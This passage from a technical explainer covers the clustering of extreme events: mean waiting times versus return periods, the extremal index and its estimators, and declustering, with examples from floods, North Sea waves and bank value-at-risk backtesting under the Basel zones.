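So "once in 20 months" can be an accurate average gap and still be a poor estimate of the wait until the next exceedance. The mean waiting time also gives a better idea of the risk than the average gap does. Volpi and colleagues find that in their two-state chains, the chance of an exceedance within one mean waiting time stays at about 63% for high levels, however strong the dependence. Independent periods give the same figure for one return period.

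### What monthly quantiles alone can say about horizon risk

Usually a planner has a forecast quantile for each month but no model of how months are related. The exceedance probabilities then confine horizon risk to a range. At least one exceedance in n periods is at least as likely as an exceedance in the first period, so the risk cannot be below p. It also cannot be above np, because the expected number of exceedances counts every stretch that has any exceedance at least once. Hence

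p ≤ horizon risk ≤ min(1, np)

For twelve monthly probabilities of 5%, the risk over the year lies between 5% and 60%, and independence gives 46%.

Both ends of the range are possible. The contract that arrives in 5% of years and affects every month gives a risk of 5%. If a huge order arrives exactly every 20 months and the date of the last one is unknown, the probability that one falls within the next 12 months is 12/20, or 60%. If the monthly probabilities differ, the lower limit is the largest of them and the upper limit is their sum, capped at 1. With four months at 10% and eight at 5%, the risk lies between 10% and 80%, and would be 56% under independence.

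Such a range is too wide for most decisions, but knowing how often one exceedance directly follows another can narrow it a lot. Suppose the distributor knows that 30% of exceedances are followed by another in the next month. We can count each unbroken run of exceedances once, in the month it starts or in the first month of the year if it is already under way. The expected number of runs in a year is then 0.05 + 11 × 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.435. A year with any exceedance has at least one run, so the risk is at most 43.5%, which is below the figure for independence.

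The lower limit rises too. The chance of an exceedance in at least one of the first two months is 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 8.5%, so the risk for the whole year is at least 8.5%. A Markov chain with the same probabilities gives a risk of 37% for the year. The 37% assumes that the next month's probability depends only on the latest month, while the range from 8.5% to 43.5% requires only that the sequence is stationary.

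### How strong does the dependence have to be?

Volpi and colleagues compare two-state Markov chains with a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus random noise, and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values. They assume normally distributed values and choose each chain's probabilities to match a pair of neighbouring values with correlation ρ. The chain in the table above corresponds to a ρ of about 0.74.

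For levels with a return period of around five periods, they find that the mean waiting time in the chain is about twice the mean recurrence time when ρ is 0.75, and about eight times when ρ is 0.99. The ratio falls towards 1 at very high levels, because the extreme values of a normal process become less dependent on each other as the level rises. Their formula gives these mean waiting times:

| Return period (T) | Mean wait, ρ = 0.5 | Mean wait, ρ = 0.75 |
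|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 18 |
| 100 | 114 | 145 |
| 10,000 | about 10,200 | about 11,600 |

The decline is slow. With a correlation of 0.75, the wait is about 45% longer than the return period for a 100-period event and still 16% longer for a 10,000-period event.

Volpi and colleagues conclude that differences from the independent case are small to negligible when ρ is below about 0.5, and that one can then safely ignore the correlation. This is reasonable for rare floods but less so for the levels that a warehouse might use. With ρ = 0.5 and a return period of ten, the two-state chain gives a ten-period risk of 67% just after an exceedance, close to the 65% for independent periods. From an arbitrary start, however, the risk is 55%, and a planner might well care about that difference of ten percentage points from the independent case.

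Among the largest effects they report is a risk of about 90% of another exceedance within ten periods of the last one, for a return period of ten and ρ = 0.99. Almost all of this risk falls in the next period, because the next value is nearly the same as the last, so the figure mostly reflects the same episode continuing.

The AR(1) process generally has longer waits than the matching chain. The chain treats all quiet periods alike, but in an AR(1) process the value may be just below the level or far below it, and it is more likely to be far below after a long quiet spell. The expected further wait therefore grows with the time since the last exceedance, contrary to the common feeling that a flood is "overdue" after many quiet years. It starts at the mean recurrence time and levels off, above the mean waiting time from an arbitrary moment, once the quiet spell is longer than about 1/(1 −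 ρ) periods, which is 4 periods for ρ = 0.75 and 100 for ρ = 0.99.

All of these results depend on the normal distribution, as Volpi and colleagues acknowledge. *Return period for time-dependent processes*, a set of workshop slides by Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015), also considers a joint distribution whose extreme values remain dependent however high the level. If the chance that one exceedance follows another stays at 50%, the mean wait given by the formula for the chain is about twice the return period, even for the rarest events. The extremal index measures how much clustering remains at such levels. A correlation calculated from ordinary months does not show how much remains, because two sequences with the same correlation can behave very differently at their extremes.

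### Sequences with long memory

In an AR(1) process, the correlation between two values falls by a constant factor with each additional period between them. In a long-memory process it falls much more slowly, as a power of the time between them, so conditions decades ago are still somewhat correlated with present ones. The slides include a long-memory process with the correlation between neighbouring values held at 0.75. Its mean wait increases as the memory gets longer, so two sequences with the same month-to-month correlation can have different waiting times.

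Altmann and Kantz simulated long-memory sequences of about 30 million normally distributed values and recorded the gaps between exceedances of a level with p = 1%. Kac's theorem fixes the mean gap at 100, but the distribution was far from geometric, with many short gaps and a few extremely long ones. The gaps were described well by a stretched exponential curve, in which the probability of a gap of length t falls as exp[−(bt)^γ]. The mean gap sets b, and γ is the exponent of the correlation's power-law decay. When γ is 0.5, the curve implies a mean wait of 1.67 times the mean gap. Altmann and Kantz stress that the curve applies only to linear processes, in which the correlations determine all the other dependence. Other long-memory systems have different gap distributions.

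Long memory also correlates successive gaps, which a two-state Markov chain cannot do. In *Correlations between rare events due to long-term memory*, Biswas and Guérin (2025) study how long a normally distributed process takes to reach a high level and how long it then takes to reach it again, after a short pause to avoid counting the same crossing twice. They derive the size of the correlation between the two times, which is positive, and confirm it with simulations. A long first wait suggests that slowly changing background conditions are keeping the process away from the level, and those conditions will probably persist.

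The strength of the effect depends on ε = A(L/l)²/T^α, where L/l is the level in standard deviations, T is the mean wait, and A and α describe how the correlation decays with time. If ε is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the formula gives an expected second wait about 9% below average after a very short first wait, and about 13% above average after a first wait three times the mean. As the level rises, T grows much faster than L², so the effect weakens, but only gradually. With α = 0.5, an event must become 100 times rarer for the factor T^α to reduce the effect tenfold.

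## How is clustering measured and allowed for?

If each month has a 5% chance of an exceedance, the chance of at least one in the year can be anywhere from 5% to 60%, depending on how the exceedances cluster. For high fixed levels, statisticians usually measure clustering with the extremal index, θ, a number from 0 to 1. Multiplying the number of dependent periods by θ gives the equivalent number of independent periods.

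### The extremal index

Let F(u) be the probability that one value stays at or below a level u. The maximum of n independent values stays at or below u with probability F(u)^n. For many dependent stationary sequences, the probability at high levels is close to

P(maximum of n values ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

If the extremal index is θ, n dependent periods carry about the same risk of at least one exceedance as nθ independent ones. If the chance of an exceedance in each period, p, is 1% and θ is 0.5, the risk over 100 periods is about 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, compared with 63% under independence.

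The formal definition raises the level as n grows, so that the expected number of exceedances stays near a constant τ. The probability of no exceedance then approaches e^(−τ) for independent values and e^(−θτ) for dependent ones. The statistician M. R. Leadbetter named θ in 1983, although *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (Borovkov and Novak, 2010) traces the underlying observation to 1965. The theory requires values far apart in time to be nearly independent. Leadbetter found in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences* that, under general conditions of this kind, local clustering does not change the type of distribution that maxima follow.

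This result answers half of Benson's objection to Gumbel's method for annual floods, because dependence between days does not change the family of curves. However, dependence reduces the effective number of days in a year from 365 to 365θ, which strengthens Benson's other complaint that 365 values are too few.

A simple sequence shows where θ comes from. Suppose Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, … are independent draws from the same distribution, and each value in the sequence is the larger of two neighbouring draws, so that X₁ = max(Z₁, Z₂) and X₂ = max(Z₂, Z₃). If each draw is at or below u with probability G, then F(u) = G². The first n values depend on n + 1 draws, and their maximum is at or below u only if all those draws are. This has probability G^(n+1) = F(u)^((n+1)/2), which is close to F(u)^(n/2) for large n, so θ = 1/2. Each very high draw appears in two successive values, so exceedances come in pairs.

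If the distributor's monthly demand behaved like this and exceeded 1,200 units 5% of the time, the chance of at least one exceedance in twelve months would be 28%. The approximation with θ = 1/2 gives 26%, and the formula for independent months gives 46%. The expected number of exceedances is 0.6 in every case.

Engineers also use θ to convert a daily probability into an annual return period. *Modeling All Exceedances Above a Threshold Using an Extremal Dependence Structure* (Ribatet, Ouarda and colleagues, 2008) finds the T-year flood level u by setting F(u)^(365θ) equal to 1 − 1/T. For a 100-year flood, the chance of exceedance on any one day is about 1 in 36,300 if days are independent and 1 in 18,200 if θ is 0.5. When θ is 0.5, the river is above the level on an average of two days a century, usually during the same flood. An engineer who ignored the clustering would choose a higher level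 than a 100-year standard requires.

### Clusters that arrive at random

At high levels, exceedances usually approach a compound Poisson process, in which clusters arrive independently at a constant average rate and each contains a random number of exceedances. Clusters occur at a rate of pθ per period and contain 1/θ exceedances on average, so the overall exceedance rate is p.

The gaps between exceedances are then of two kinds. A share 1 − θ are short gaps inside clusters, and the remaining share θ are long gaps between clusters, which are exponentially distributed with mean 1/(pθ). If we treat the short gaps as negligible, the overall mean is θ × 1/(pθ), or 1/p, as Kac's theorem requires. A planner who starts at an arbitrary moment is almost certainly between clusters, so the mean waiting time is 1/(pθ), the return period divided by θ. With p = 5% and θ = 0.5, the return period is 20 months,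 but the distributor should expect to wait about 40 months for the next exceedance.

The extremal index, θ, does not measure how cluster sizes vary around their mean. Borovkov and Novak prove that any distribution of cluster sizes is possible. For example, θ is 0.5 both when every cluster is a pair and when 90% of clusters are single exceedances and 10% are runs of eleven. The variance of the number of exceedances over a long horizon is twice the mean in the first case and 6.5 times the mean in the second. A distributor who can survive two bad months in a row but not eleven needs to know the distribution of cluster sizes as well as θ.

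The mean cluster size is usually 1/θ, but Smith (1987) constructed a stationary sequence for which it is not. In that sequence, the length of a run of high values depends on how high they are. This exception matters more for theory than for practice, but it is why careful definitions of θ start from the maximum instead of the cluster size.

### Three ways to estimate θ

Suppose the distributor has 240 months of records, with twelve exceedances in months 6, 7, 40, 41, 43, 52, 143, 144, 145, 165, 221 and 222. *Heuristic Tools for the Estimation of the Extremal Index* (Ferreira, 2018) compares many estimators of θ, most of which are based on one of three ideas.

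The runs estimator ends a cluster once r quiet periods in a row have followed an exceedance, and divides the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. With r = 1, month 42 separates months 40 and 41 from month 43, so there are seven clusters and the estimate is 7/12, or 0.58. With r = 2, month 43 joins months 40 and 41, which leaves six clusters and an estimate of 0.50. With r = 9, month 52 also joins the cluster before it, and the estimate falls to 0.42.

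The blocks estimator cuts the record into blocks of equal length and counts each block with any exceedance as one cluster. Seven of the distributor's 20 years have an exceedance, so the estimate is again 7/12. The agreement is accidental, because the boundary after month 144 cuts one cluster in two. Longer blocks would merge separate clusters.

A variant uses the definition of θ directly. Thirteen of the 20 years are quiet, so solving 0.95^(12θ) = 13/20 gives θ = 0.70. This estimate still depends on where the years begin. Sliding blocks reduce that dependence by using every stretch of twelve consecutive months. Of the 229 stretches in the record, 159 are quiet, which gives an estimate of 0.59.

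The intervals estimator, from Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, needs no rule for identifying clusters. In the compound Poisson process the mean gap is 1/p and the mean of the squared gaps is 2/(θp²). It follows that

θ = 2 × (mean gap)² / (mean squared gap)

Clustering produces many short gaps and a few very long ones, which raises the mean square and lowers θ. Because real gaps are whole numbers of at least one period, the estimator includes a small correction. For N exceedances with gaps T₁ to T_(N−1), at least one of them longer than two periods, it is

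θ = 2 × [Σ(Tᵢ − 1)]² / [(N − 1) × Σ(Tᵢ − 1)(Tᵢ − 2)]

and any result above 1 counts as 1. The distributor's eleven gaps give 2 × 205² / (11 × 12,370), or 0.62.

| Estimator | Choice | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 quiet month ends a cluster | 0.58 |
| Runs | 2 to 8 quiet months | 0.50 |
| Runs | 9 to 19 quiet months | 0.42 |
| Blocks, simple ratio | Calendar years | 0.58 |
| Blocks, from the share of quiet years | Calendar years | 0.70 |
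| Sliding blocks | 12 months | 0.59 |
| Intervals | None | 0.62 |

These estimates correspond to mean cluster sizes from 1.4 to 2.4 months, and twelve exceedances are too few to choose between them. Errors can remain large even with longer records. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (Cheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested several estimators on simulated records of 365 values with known θ. The intervals estimator had a typical error of 16% to 24% in most settings and 79% in the hardest one.

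All three approaches also require a choice of level. A lower level provides more exceedances and a steadier estimate, but that estimate may describe the clustering of moderately high values instead of the very high ones that matter. Ferreira plots the estimate against the number of exceedances used and looks for a stretch where it stays roughly constant, though some records have no such stretch.

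### Declustering

An alternative to correcting for clusters is declustering, which reduces each cluster to a single event, usually its highest value. The analyst can then apply the formulas for independent events. Keeping only the largest flood of each year is a crude form of declustering.

The rule used to separate clusters can affect the estimate of θ even when there are plenty of data. One of Ferreira's test processes takes the largest of three numbers as each period's value: a third of the current draw, a sixth of the previous draw and half of the draw before that. The draws have a heavy tail, in which doubling a high level halves the chance of exceeding it. At a high threshold, a draw that causes any exceedances is equally likely to cause one, two or three, so the mean cluster size is two and θ is 1/2. When it causes two, there is always a quiet period between them. A rule that ends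 clusters after one quiet period splits these pairs and gives an estimate of 2/3 however long the record is. A rule that requires two quiet periods keeps the pairs together and gives the correct value of 1/2.

Ferro and Segers warn that the choice of rule often has a significant effect on estimates of cluster characteristics. They propose to estimate θ first, from the gaps alone, and use it to decide how many of the longest gaps count as breaks between clusters. For the distributor, this method treats the six longest gaps as breaks and finds seven clusters. The shortest of the six has only one quiet month, so a manager who knew that a single promotion had caused the orders in months 40 to 43 would reasonably treat those orders as one cluster.

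In *Some aspects of extreme value statistics under serial dependence*, Drees (2007) considers declustering most appropriate when clusters are short, clearly separate and physically meaningful, such as storms at sea. When clusters are long, keeping one value from each wastes most of the data. One can instead use all exceedances to estimate p and allow for dependence only when calculating the margin of error.

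Ribatet and colleagues instead fit a Markov chain to all daily river flows above a threshold. They report that this approach estimates flood peaks at 50 French gauges more accurately than conventional declustering, especially with their best model, which allows for floods rising faster than they recede.

Declustering a record lowers its rate of events. In the distributor's record, exceedances come 20 months apart on average, while the six clusters found with a two-month rule come about 40 months apart, so "once in 20 months" and "once in 40 months" can both describe the same level. The rate of exceedances determines the budget for monthly emergency shipments. The rate of clusters is more useful if the cost comes from setting up an emergency supplier, who can then deliver for as long as the shortage lasts.

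### Waves and wind at sea

Offshore engineers face the same choice between counting hours and counting storms. In 2021, Mackay, de Hauteclocque and colleagues showed how much it can matter in *The Effect of Serial Correlation in Environmental Conditions*. If waves exceed ten metres in only one storm a century, and stay above that height for six hours, treating hours as independent gives six events a century instead of one. Counting hours is still useful for metal fatigue, which accumulates with every large wave, but engineers need to count storms for a structure that fails the first time a wave is too high.

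Mackay and colleagues define a version of θ for each level as the return period calculated under independence divided by the true return period. If this ratio is 0.2, a level with a calculated return period of 20 years has a true return period of 100 years. For an exponential tail with scale σ, assuming independence makes the design level for a given return period too high by σ × ln(1/θ), which is 0.7σ when θ is 0.5 and 1.6σ when θ is 0.2. The error is larger for heavier tails.

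They tested this with 50 years of hourly wave and wind data from the central North Sea. They identified storm peaks as the highest values within five days on either side, then resampled and rescaled the storms to create about 30,000 years of artificial data. Treating hours as independent raised the estimated one-year wave height by more than 2 metres and the 100-year height by about 1 metre. For wind speed, the error was 1.7 metres per second at the one-year level and 0.1 metres per second at the 100-year level.

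The wind and wave storms had similar shapes, so persistence alone does not explain the contrast. The distribution of peak wind speeds has a shorter tail, so even an exceptional windstorm exceeds the 100-year level only slightly, and usually for a single hour. That leaves little clustering to account for. An exceptional wave storm can exceed the level by more and for longer.

The errors were sometimes much larger for the loads and motions of ships. Mackay and colleagues simulated the bending and rolling of eight ships in three sets of sea conditions. The worst estimate of the 25-year extreme was almost twice the correct value, while others had negligible error. These results come from simulations based on real storms, not from observed failures. Ignoring short-term clustering here leads to a safer but heavier and more expensive structure.

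### Clustering that fades at higher levels

The extremal index is a limit, and a sequence can be far from that limit at any level a planner would use. Common normally distributed processes have θ = 1, the same value as independent periods, yet their exceedances cluster at practical levels. For the AR(1) process with a correlation of 0.75 between neighbouring values, the chance that an exceedance is followed by a period without one is about 50% for a 10-period level, 68% for a 100-period level and 86% for a 10,000-period level. The chance approaches 100% so slowly that θ = 1 is a poor guide for planning a warehouse or even a flood wall.

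Estimators applied to such a process therefore give values well below 1. In Ferreira's simulations with 100 values per sample, one version of the runs estimator was on average 0.33 below the limit, which is a large bias. But the estimate partly reflects real clustering at the levels in the sample, which is often what a planner wants to know.

In *Bayesian Uncertainty Management in Temporal Dependence of Extremes*, Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2018) estimate a threshold-based index θ(x, m), the probability that none of the m periods after an exceedance of level x also exceeds x. They study daily winter flows of the River Ray in England from 1962 to 2008, with m set to four days. Their estimates rise towards 1 as the level increases, so the highest flows cluster less than moderately high ones.

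An analyst who measures θ at a moderate level on such a river and applies it to much rarer floods will underestimate their risk. Suppose θ is 0.5 at the moderate level but 0.9 at the level of the 100-year flood. Using 0.5 gives an estimated 100-year flood level whose true annual chance of being exceeded is 1 − 0.99^(0.9/0.5), or 1.8%, which is a return period of about 56 years. Ignoring the clustering would have been safer and, in this case, more accurate.

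Not every river behaves like the Ray. Ribatet and colleagues examined how often one day's very high flow follows another at 50 French gauges with an average of 60 years of daily data. At most gauges, the dependence seemed to persist at the highest levels they could examine. At 13, the estimates were compatible with no remaining dependence, but nine of those estimates were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Even a long record may not show whether a river's clustering persists or fades, and the two possibilities give different design levels.

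### Flood flows and insurance claims

Cheng and colleagues estimate θ for the Trinity River in Texas and the Choctawhatchee River in Florida, using about a century of daily flows for each. They also estimate θ for about 48 years of National Flood Insurance Program building claims in the two states. In addition, they estimate the median of the largest daily value over 10 and 50 years.

| Record | θ | Mean cluster size | Median 10-year maximum | Median 50-year maximum |
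|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas river | 0.05 | 20.5 days | 234,000 ft³/s | 664,000 ft³/s |
| Florida river | 0.06 | 17.9 days | 65,500 ft³/s | 128,000 ft³/s |
| Texas claims | 0.31 | 3.2 days | $1.0 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Florida claims | 0.31 | 3.2 days | $114 million | $834 million |

The rivers stay high for weeks, while days with very large claims come in groups of about three. A θ of 0.05 means that the highest daily flow in a year on the Trinity is distributed roughly like the highest of 18 independent days. If θ were still 0.05 at a level exceeded on one day in 3,650, separate floods above that level would be about 200 years apart on average, not ten.

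Cheng and colleagues chose gauges that suited their method, so the two rivers are not typical of their states. The analysis also assumes that conditions stayed the same throughout the record. The maxima are much less certain than the cluster sizes. The 95% interval for Florida's 50-year maximum claim runs from $23 million to $31 billion.

Cheng and colleagues calculate the 10- and 50-year maxima without θ, from the maxima of long blocks of data. These block maxima already reflect any clustering within the blocks, so applying θ would allow for the same dependence twice. The cluster sizes are useful for a different practical question, such as how many days in a row claims staff may have to work at full capacity.

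### When clusters have no clear end

Declustering assumes that dependence ends within a reasonable time, after which the next cluster arrives at random. Storms often meet this condition. Mackay and colleagues cite earlier work in which peak wave heights four to five days apart were effectively independent, once the researchers had removed the seasonal pattern. But slower influences, such as the shifting pattern of air pressure called the North Atlantic Oscillation, can group the storms themselves by making a whole winter stormier than usual. An analyst who has correctly identified each windstorm may still find several in one winter and none in the next.

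Dividing the variance of the yearly number of clusters by its mean is a useful check on whether clusters occur independently. A ratio well above 1, the value for a Poisson distribution, indicates that the clusters are themselves clustered. The negative binomial distribution used to extend Langbein's formula then describes the counts better than the Poisson does. With only a few decades of data the ratio is imprecise, so a value near 1 is weak evidence of independence.

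Financial losses are a harder case. In *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024) studied 15,605 daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1961 to 2022. They estimated θ at 0.20 for large losses, or about five days per cluster. They then kept the largest gains and losses, dropping any that fell within a set number of days of a larger one already kept. If this had left only independent events, the estimate of θ for the remaining days would have been close to 1.

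| Days dropped on either side | θ for the remaining days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.13–0.28 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.17–0.35 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.25–0.52 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.32–0.58 |

θ was well below 1 even with a month of trading days between the retained extremes. Market turbulence can last for many months, so large losses belong to episodes far longer than the five-day clusters inferred from θ. For such data it may be better to forecast the changing level of risk than to search for independent clusters.

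In Altmann and Kantz's simulations of long-memory processes, no clear division separated short gaps within clusters from long gaps between them. Their stretched exponential curve with an exponent of 0.5 and a compound Poisson process with θ = 0.6 both have a mean wait of 1.67 times the mean gap, but their gap distributions differ. In the compound Poisson process, about 43% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the mean and 0.15% are longer than ten times the mean. Under the stretched exponential, the figures are 18% and 0.38%.

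No other value of θ would fix this, because the two curves have different shapes. The compound Poisson process also treats successive waits between clusters as independent, but under long memory a long wait makes another long wait more likely. A planner who used θ = 0.6 here would get the average wait right but underestimate the chance of a very long quiet period, when an organization may let its emergency arrangements lapse.

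## If the forecast is updated every period, do exceedances still cluster?

Large trading losses come in clusters, but exceedances of a loss limit don't have to cluster if the bank updates the limit every evening. They are independent if each new limit has the right exceedance probability given everything known when it is set. Christoffersen (1998) based a framework for checking forecasts on this result in *Evaluating interval forecasts*.

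### Why exceedances of a correct moving quantile are independent

Let Iₜ equal 1 if period t brings an exceedance and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that every forecast has the right exceedance probability given all the information available when the forecaster issued it:

P(Iₜ = 1 | everything known before period t) = p

This information includes the record of earlier exceedances. If the probability is p in every detailed situation, it is also p on average over all situations that share the same record. Therefore, whatever the record,

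P(Iₜ = 1 | I₁, …, Iₜ₋₁) = p

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these conditional probabilities, which are p for each exceedance and 1 − p for each quiet period. A particular sequence of n periods with j exceedances therefore has probability p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), the same as if the periods were independent.

The proof holds for any losses, including ones that drift, jump or depend on their past in any way. All the formulas for independent periods then apply to the exceedances. A bank with a correct 1% limit has exceedances 100 days apart on average and a 92% chance of at least one in 250 trading days.

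Suppose the distributor's monthly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 units and a 95th percentile of 1,200, and follows an AR(1) process with a correlation of 0.75 between consecutive months. The best forecast of next month's 95th percentile is then 1,282 units after a month of 1,200, and 1,057 after a month of 900. Demand exceeds this updated forecast only when the month's random noise is in the top 5% of its distribution. The noise is independent from month to month, so the exceedances are too.

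### What "once in 20 months" then describes

When the quantile is updated every period, the interval between exceedances describes only how often the forecast is too low. For the distributor, demand of 1,100 units is an exceedance if the previous month's demand was 900, but demand of 1,250 is not if the previous month's was 1,200.

That interval is useful to a buyer who can adjust each order to the forecast, but not to the owner of a building that holds 1,200 units. The chance that next month's demand will exceed 1,200 is 27% after a month with demand of 1,200 and 0.03% after a month with demand of 900. Updating the forecast helps the owner anticipate these clusters but doesn't prevent them.

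The same applies to a bank whose 1% limit is $10 million in calm markets and $40 million in a crisis. Losses above the limit may be equally likely on any day, but losses above $30 million will come mostly in the crisis. If the bank can lose at most $30 million without raising new capital, knowing that losses exceed the limit once in 100 days is of little use for judging its safety.

### Forecasts that adapt too slowly

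Exceedances are independent only if their probability is right in every situation, not just on average. Suppose losses are normally distributed, markets are turbulent on 20% of days, and the standard deviation of losses is 2.5 times as high on those days as on calm ones. A bank that uses the long-run 99th percentile every day sets its limit at 4.1 times the calm-day standard deviation. Losses exceed this limit on 1% of all days, but on 5% of turbulent days and about one calm day in 50,000. Almost all exceedances therefore fall on turbulent days, so they cluster if turbulence lasts for months.

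In *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) tested forecasts of simulated returns whose volatility changes over time. For each of 4,000 days, they recorded the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the return fell. If the forecasts are correct, these percentiles are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100. When the forecast was always the long-run distribution, the percentiles were spread almost perfectly evenly, but unusually large moves in either direction clustered strongly. The clustering disappeared when they used GARCH, a standard model in which each day's forecast variance depends on the previous day's variance and the square of that day's unexpected return.

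Many banks use historical simulation, which applies the market movements of the past few years to the bank's current positions and takes a high percentile of the resulting losses as the forecast. With 250 past days, a 99th percentile depends on only the two or three largest losses. When volatility rises, the forecast therefore stays low until new large losses occur, then stays high until they drop out of the 250-day window. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2007) warns that exceedances may cluster because the method does not capture changes in volatility.

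### Forecasts with overlapping horizons

Even a perfect forecast can have dependent exceedances if it looks more than one period ahead. The proof above requires the forecaster to know each period's outcome before forecasting the next. Suppose the distributor orders from an overseas factory and must forecast demand two months ahead. In January, when it forecasts March's demand, it doesn't yet know whether February's demand will exceed the level it forecast in December.

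An unexpectedly strong February then raises demand in both February and March, and the distributor made both forecasts before seeing February. In the AR(1) example, the errors of neighbouring two-month forecasts have a correlation of 0.48. About 23% of exceedances are followed by another in the next month, compared with 5% under independence. Exceedances two or more months apart are independent, because those forecasts have no unexpected month in common.

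Longer horizons produce stronger clusters. If a bank issues a limit every day for its total loss over the next ten days, consecutive forecasts have nine days in common. With independent, normally distributed daily losses and a correct 1% limit, about 54% of exceedances are followed by another the next day. One very large daily loss can cause five exceedances in a row, which a risk manager might mistakenly blame on the model.

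Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting forecasts made h periods ahead into h separate series, each containing every h-th forecast. The exceedances within each series should be independent if the forecasts are correct. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the analyst tests each series at 5%/h. This works well with thousands of observations, but a year of ten-day limits gives each series only 25 forecasts and an average of 0.25 exceedances.

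### Tests for the number and timing of exceedances

Kupiec's test, from 1995, considers only the number of exceedances. If x exceedances occur in n periods, the observed rate is q = x/n. The test compares how probable the record is under q and under the stated p:

LR = 2 × ln{[q^x × (1 − q)^(n−x)] / [p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x)]}

A value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time if p were correct and periods were independent. For a 1% limit over 250 days, any number of exceedances from one to six passes. A bank whose true rate is 2% has only a 24% chance of recording seven or more exceedances.

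Christoffersen's Markov test compares the exceedance rate on days after an exceedance with the rate on all other days. The two rates should be equal if exceedances are independent. In a year with three independent exceedances, the chance that any two fall on consecutive days is 2.4%, so even one such pair is suspicious. The test does not detect clusters whose exceedances are two or three days apart.

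Duration tests use all the gaps between exceedances. If exceedances are independent, the chance of another one stays constant as a gap lengthens, but if they cluster, it starts high and then falls. Berkowitz and colleagues describe a version that fits a Weibull distribution to the gaps and tests whether its shape parameter b equals 1, the value at which the chance is constant. A value below 1 indicates clustering.

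The Engle–Manganelli test checks whether anything known in advance helps predict an exceedance. Berkowitz and colleagues use the previous day's exceedance and the forecast level as predictors. Including the level detects forecasts that pass the other tests for the wrong reason. For example, a distributor could forecast zero units in a random 5% of months and a billion in the rest. Exceedances would be independent and occur 5% of the time, but the forecast level would predict each one.

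Berkowitz and colleagues compared the power of these tests, the chance that they detect a bad forecast. They fitted GARCH models to the daily profits of four trading desks at a large bank, simulated profits from the models, and forecast the 1% limit by historical simulation with a 250-day window. They set each test to give a false alarm 10% of the time. The table shows the range of detection rates across the four desks.

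| Test | 250 days | 1,500 days |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | 7–23% | 3–20% |
| Duration (Weibull) | 8–16% | 4–39% |
| Duration (geometric) | 14–41% | 4–60% |
| Engle–Manganelli | 33–47% | 62–74% |

On one desk, the Markov test detected the bad forecast less often than its false alarm rate of 10%. With a year of data, even the best test missed more than half the failures. These figures exclude simulated records with too few exceedances to test, which were about 30% of the 250-day records for the Weibull version. Passing all these tests after one year is therefore very weak evidence that a bank's exceedances don't cluster.

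### The Basel zones

Under rules that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision introduced in 1996, a bank counts how many times its daily loss exceeded its 1% value-at-risk (VaR), the loss it should exceed on 1% of days, over the last 250 trading days. If the VaR forecasts are correct, there are 2.5 exceedances on average. Supervisors use the count to assign the bank to a zone, and more exceedances can increase the capital it must hold. The probabilities below assume that exceedances are independent.

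| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% |

The zones remain part of the Basel Committee's current market-risk standard, though capital now depends mainly on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The multiplier on that capital rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red zone. The Committee set January 2023 as the starting date, but several large jurisdictions postponed it. Under the standard, individual trading desks also lose permission to use their own models if they have more than 12 exceedances of a 1% limit, or more than 30 of a 2.5% limit, in a year.

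The zones depend only on the count, so four exceedances in one week leave a bank in the green zone, just as four spread across the year would. Long clusters, however, do affect the yearly count. If the turbulent days in the earlier example filled one whole year in every five, the bank's long-run rate would still be exactly 1%, but it would average 12.5 exceedances in the turbulent year, with an 81% chance of being in the red zone, and would have almost none in the other four.

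### Five American banks before and during the financial crisis

O’Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied the daily 1% VaR of five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007. Over the whole period, the exceedance rate was statistically consistent with 1% at four of the five banks. But they strongly rejected independence at all five, because almost all the exceedances occurred during the crisis.

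They also calculated benchmark limits for each bank with a GARCH model fitted to two years of its daily trading results. The table compares exceedance rates. Exceedances are classed as clustered if the Markov or duration test rejected independence at the 5% level.

| Bank | Bank's VaR before the crisis | Bank's VaR in the crisis | Clustering within the crisis | GARCH benchmark in the crisis | Clustering within the crisis |
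|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.0% | Yes | 3.3% | No |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | No | 3.4% | No |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | No | 3.1% | No |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.1% | Yes | 2.4% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | Yes | 3.1% | No |

The banks' limits were too high before the crisis and far too low during it, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. During the crisis, exceedances that should have happened once in 100 days happened once every 10 to 37 days. The earlier limits were too high partly because the trading results included fees and interest, which are usually positive, while VaR covered only changes in the value of the banks' positions.

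Bank 2's results show why a high exceedance rate and clustering need separate tests. During the crisis, its limit was so low that exceedances occurred on one day in ten, but the tests detected no clustering among them. Over the bank's full record, exceedances were heavily concentrated because there were almost none before the crisis.

O'Brien and Szerszen attribute most of the failure to slow adjustment. The banks used one to five years of market data, and their updates lagged by about a month on average. In the crisis, movements lasting less than three months accounted for at least 80% of the variation in the size of daily profits and losses, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in the banks' VaR. For the GARCH limits, that share was 32% to 90%.

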